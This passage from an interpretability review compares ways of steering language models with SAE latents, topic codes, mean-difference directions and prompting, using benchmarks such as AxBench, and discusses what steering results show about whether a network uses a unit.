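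In the strong version, strength comes back under another name. If $t$ is the topic code and $c_1$ to $c_8$ are the codes the head chose, from most to least similar, the head's output changes from $c_1 + \dots + c_8$ to

$$c_1 + \dots + c_7 + t \quad \text{(mild)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 8t \quad \text{(strong)}$$

The strong version uses the topic direction at eight times its normal strength and removes everything else from that head. An analyst could also use two or five copies instead of eight, or change fewer heads. This would let the analyst adjust the effect in steps, but they would again have to search for the right setting.

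Another way to adjust the size of the effect is to steer only some of the tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tests this with added directions. When Gemma-2-2B was steered toward less toxic text, its output became less natural and more repetitive as the share of steered tokens rose. Tamkin and colleagues steered every token, which may be part of why their stories were incoherent. But the best strength for an added direction tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, and an analyst can't make a single code stronger to compensate.

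### Prompts, mean differences and latents

Researchers have compared SAE latents with other ways of steering much more thoroughly. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the task is to follow an ordinary instruction while working in an unrelated concept. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, taken from published descriptions of SAE latents for those layers. A language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

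$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

A response rated 2, 1 and 1 on the three parts scores 1.2 overall. A zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so a method can't get a high score by repeating "football" endlessly or by answering well while ignoring the concept.

The simplest way to get a steering direction is to subtract one average from another. Wu and colleagues average the activations on 72 texts that contain the concept, subtract the average for 72 that don't, and scale the result to length 1. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). They then add a multiple of this direction to the activations, as they do with a latent's decoder direction.

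The table also shows how well each method detects a concept, measured as the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
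| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the latents on 94.5 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and the mean difference beat them on 58.7 per cent. The latents' average score was also only 0.165. A response scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency, so at least 83 per cent of responses got a zero for at least one of the three.

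The last two rows show that a method can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. Choosing latents by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering, and the classifier's direction was among the best at detection and the worst at steering. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that correlations poorly predict the effect of changing a latent.

AxBench tests a latent together with its description. If the description is wrong, steering with the latent produces the wrong concept and scores zero, even if the latent has a clear and consistent effect. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result. Prompting also has an advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions.

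### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. It distinguishes latents that mainly respond to the model's input from latents that mainly affect its output. In Gemma-2-9B and its smaller version, the first kind was common in early layers and the second in the last third of layers, and few latents did both.

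To find latents that affect the output, they multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then turn the latent up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of those tokens the model now ranks highest. With $p$ for that token's probability, $r$ for its rank and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, the output score is

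$$\text{output score} = \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p\right]_{\text{steered}} - \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p\right]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The vocabulary is so large that, for any token the model might plausibly choose, the score is close to the rise in its probability.

One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. At moderate strengths it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd, but at high strength the model only repeated "hair".

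Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on the larger Gemma model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

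Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. In layer 31, three quarters of the gain over the original benchmark was there before any filtering, so it must come from other differences in the set-up. The filtered scores also leave out concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts, so the two aren't directly comparable. Filtering helps someone who wants to know which latents are worth steering with, but not someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept whose latent has been filtered out.

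In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the descriptions instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to the tags they best predicted. They kept the 50 best matches that also had an acceptable output score, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, the latents scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting. Filtering by output score improved the results only a little, which suggests that bad descriptions were a large part of the problem.

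These concepts may also have been easier. Each tag had to occur at least 50 times, which favours popular subjects, and prompting also did better on them. The LoRA figure comes from the original AxBench concepts, so it isn't directly comparable.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the 65,536 latents of an SAE for an image model. To test steering, they gave a blank white image to a model that answers questions about pictures, set one latent to a high value and asked what the image showed. They then compared the one-word answer with the latent's label. Only 19 per cent of latents were above average both at matching their label and at steering towards it.

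That figure is less bad than it sounds, because many latents fall below average by definition. More importantly, a good label barely helps predict whether a latent will steer. Overall, 44 per cent of latents steered better than average, and among those that matched their label well, the share was only 49 per cent.

They discarded the latents with the lowest combined interpretability and steering scores, kept about 30,000, and trained new units for concepts that a user had requested but the SAE lacked. Across their models, interpretability rose by 32.1 per cent and steering by 14.5 per cent. Much of this improvement comes from discarding the weak latents. In one model, the average steering score was 0.198 for the original latents, 0.263 for those kept and 0.231 for the new units. But the new units add missing concepts, which filtering the existing latents cannot do.

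None of these comparisons includes codes or single neurons. Mack and colleagues' parity features steered slightly better than SAE latents, but their strengths are continuous, so the result doesn't show how well on-or-off codes would steer. There is some evidence that single neurons can control a model's output, such as the neuron that switches Llama's answer from a capital to its state, but nobody has tested neurons and codes on the same steering task.

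### Success, fluency and side effects

How steering methods rank depends on the metric. Tamkin and colleagues counted keywords, which rewards strong steering because even nonsense can contain the keywords. AxBench uses a harmonic mean that includes scores for expressing the concept and following the instruction, which favours moderate steering. Stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction for every method, and in early layers the concept score eventually fell too.

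Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. Perplexity can miss repetition, the most common failure, because a repeated word is easy to predict once the repetition has started. *A Coin Flip Per Token* therefore also counts repeated runs of three or four tokens. Neither measure would detect a fluent answer to the wrong question.

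A method can also do well on all of these and still change things that nobody checked. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two kinds of unreliability for 300 latents in each of four models. Stability is how similar an edit's effect on the next-token scores is from one text to another. With $\Delta_i$ for the change on text $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ for the average change over $n$ texts, it is

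$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|$$

Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the output.

Duan tried to predict both spread and stability from facts available before steering, such as how crowded a latent's neighbourhood in the dictionary is. The predictions worked fairly well in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, and less well in Gemma-2-2B. When Duan used them to pick latents for new texts, the picks improved on both measures only in GPT-2. In Pythia they were more stable, without a clear reduction in spread, and in Llama they had less spread but weren't more stable.

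Both measures can overrate a latent. Because the formula takes an absolute value, an edit can get a perfect score even if it promotes "football" in one text and suppresses it in another, as long as the two changes lie along the same line. Dividing by the size of the effect gives a latent a better score if it changes the output a lot, even if the change is unwanted. Duan also reports a stability score without the absolute value, which is better for steering text in a particular direction.

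### Steering as evidence about a unit

Prompting is the most effective way to steer a network, even though it doesn't identify any units. How well a unit steers the network is therefore a separate question from whether the network uses that unit.

Suppose a network's activation is two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and its later layers score the word "football" as $a + b$. On all ordinary text, $b$ is zero and only $a$ varies. Adding 1 to $b$ steers the network towards football as much as adding 1 to $a$ does, although the network never uses $b$ to represent anything. Setting each number to zero on football text shows the difference, because only zeroing $a$ changes the output.

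For the same reason, a high output score is weak evidence. A direction close to the one used to compute the "hair" score raises that score directly. This does not matter to someone who only wants to steer the network.

The network may use a unit even when steering with it fails. The latent for "primary" may help the model understand a question about primary schools without ever making it write the word. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, unsuited to products but useful for checking descriptions of latents. Steering can test a description of what a latent does to the output, but a correct description of what activates the latent may fail the test, because most latents that respond clearly to the input have little effect on the output.

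Activating a topic code is somewhat less likely than adding a direction to put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces. A topic code is active on some ordinary text, so the later layers have learned to process it, and in the mild version each changed head still passes on most of the codes it selected. The strong version makes a head pass on eight copies of one code, which never happens naturally because a head always selects eight different codes. The mild football result, 47.5 per cent, is therefore better evidence about what the codes do than the strong version's 95 per cent, even though the strong version gives more control.

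Even the mild result is less informative than swapping state codes, because many changes could make a model mention football, while the swap had to make the network produce the right probabilities for a particular state. Tamkin and colleagues don't report two tests that would tell us more. One is to switch on random codes in the same heads, which would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right codes. The other is to switch the football codes off while the model reads and continues an article about football, which would show whether the model needs them.
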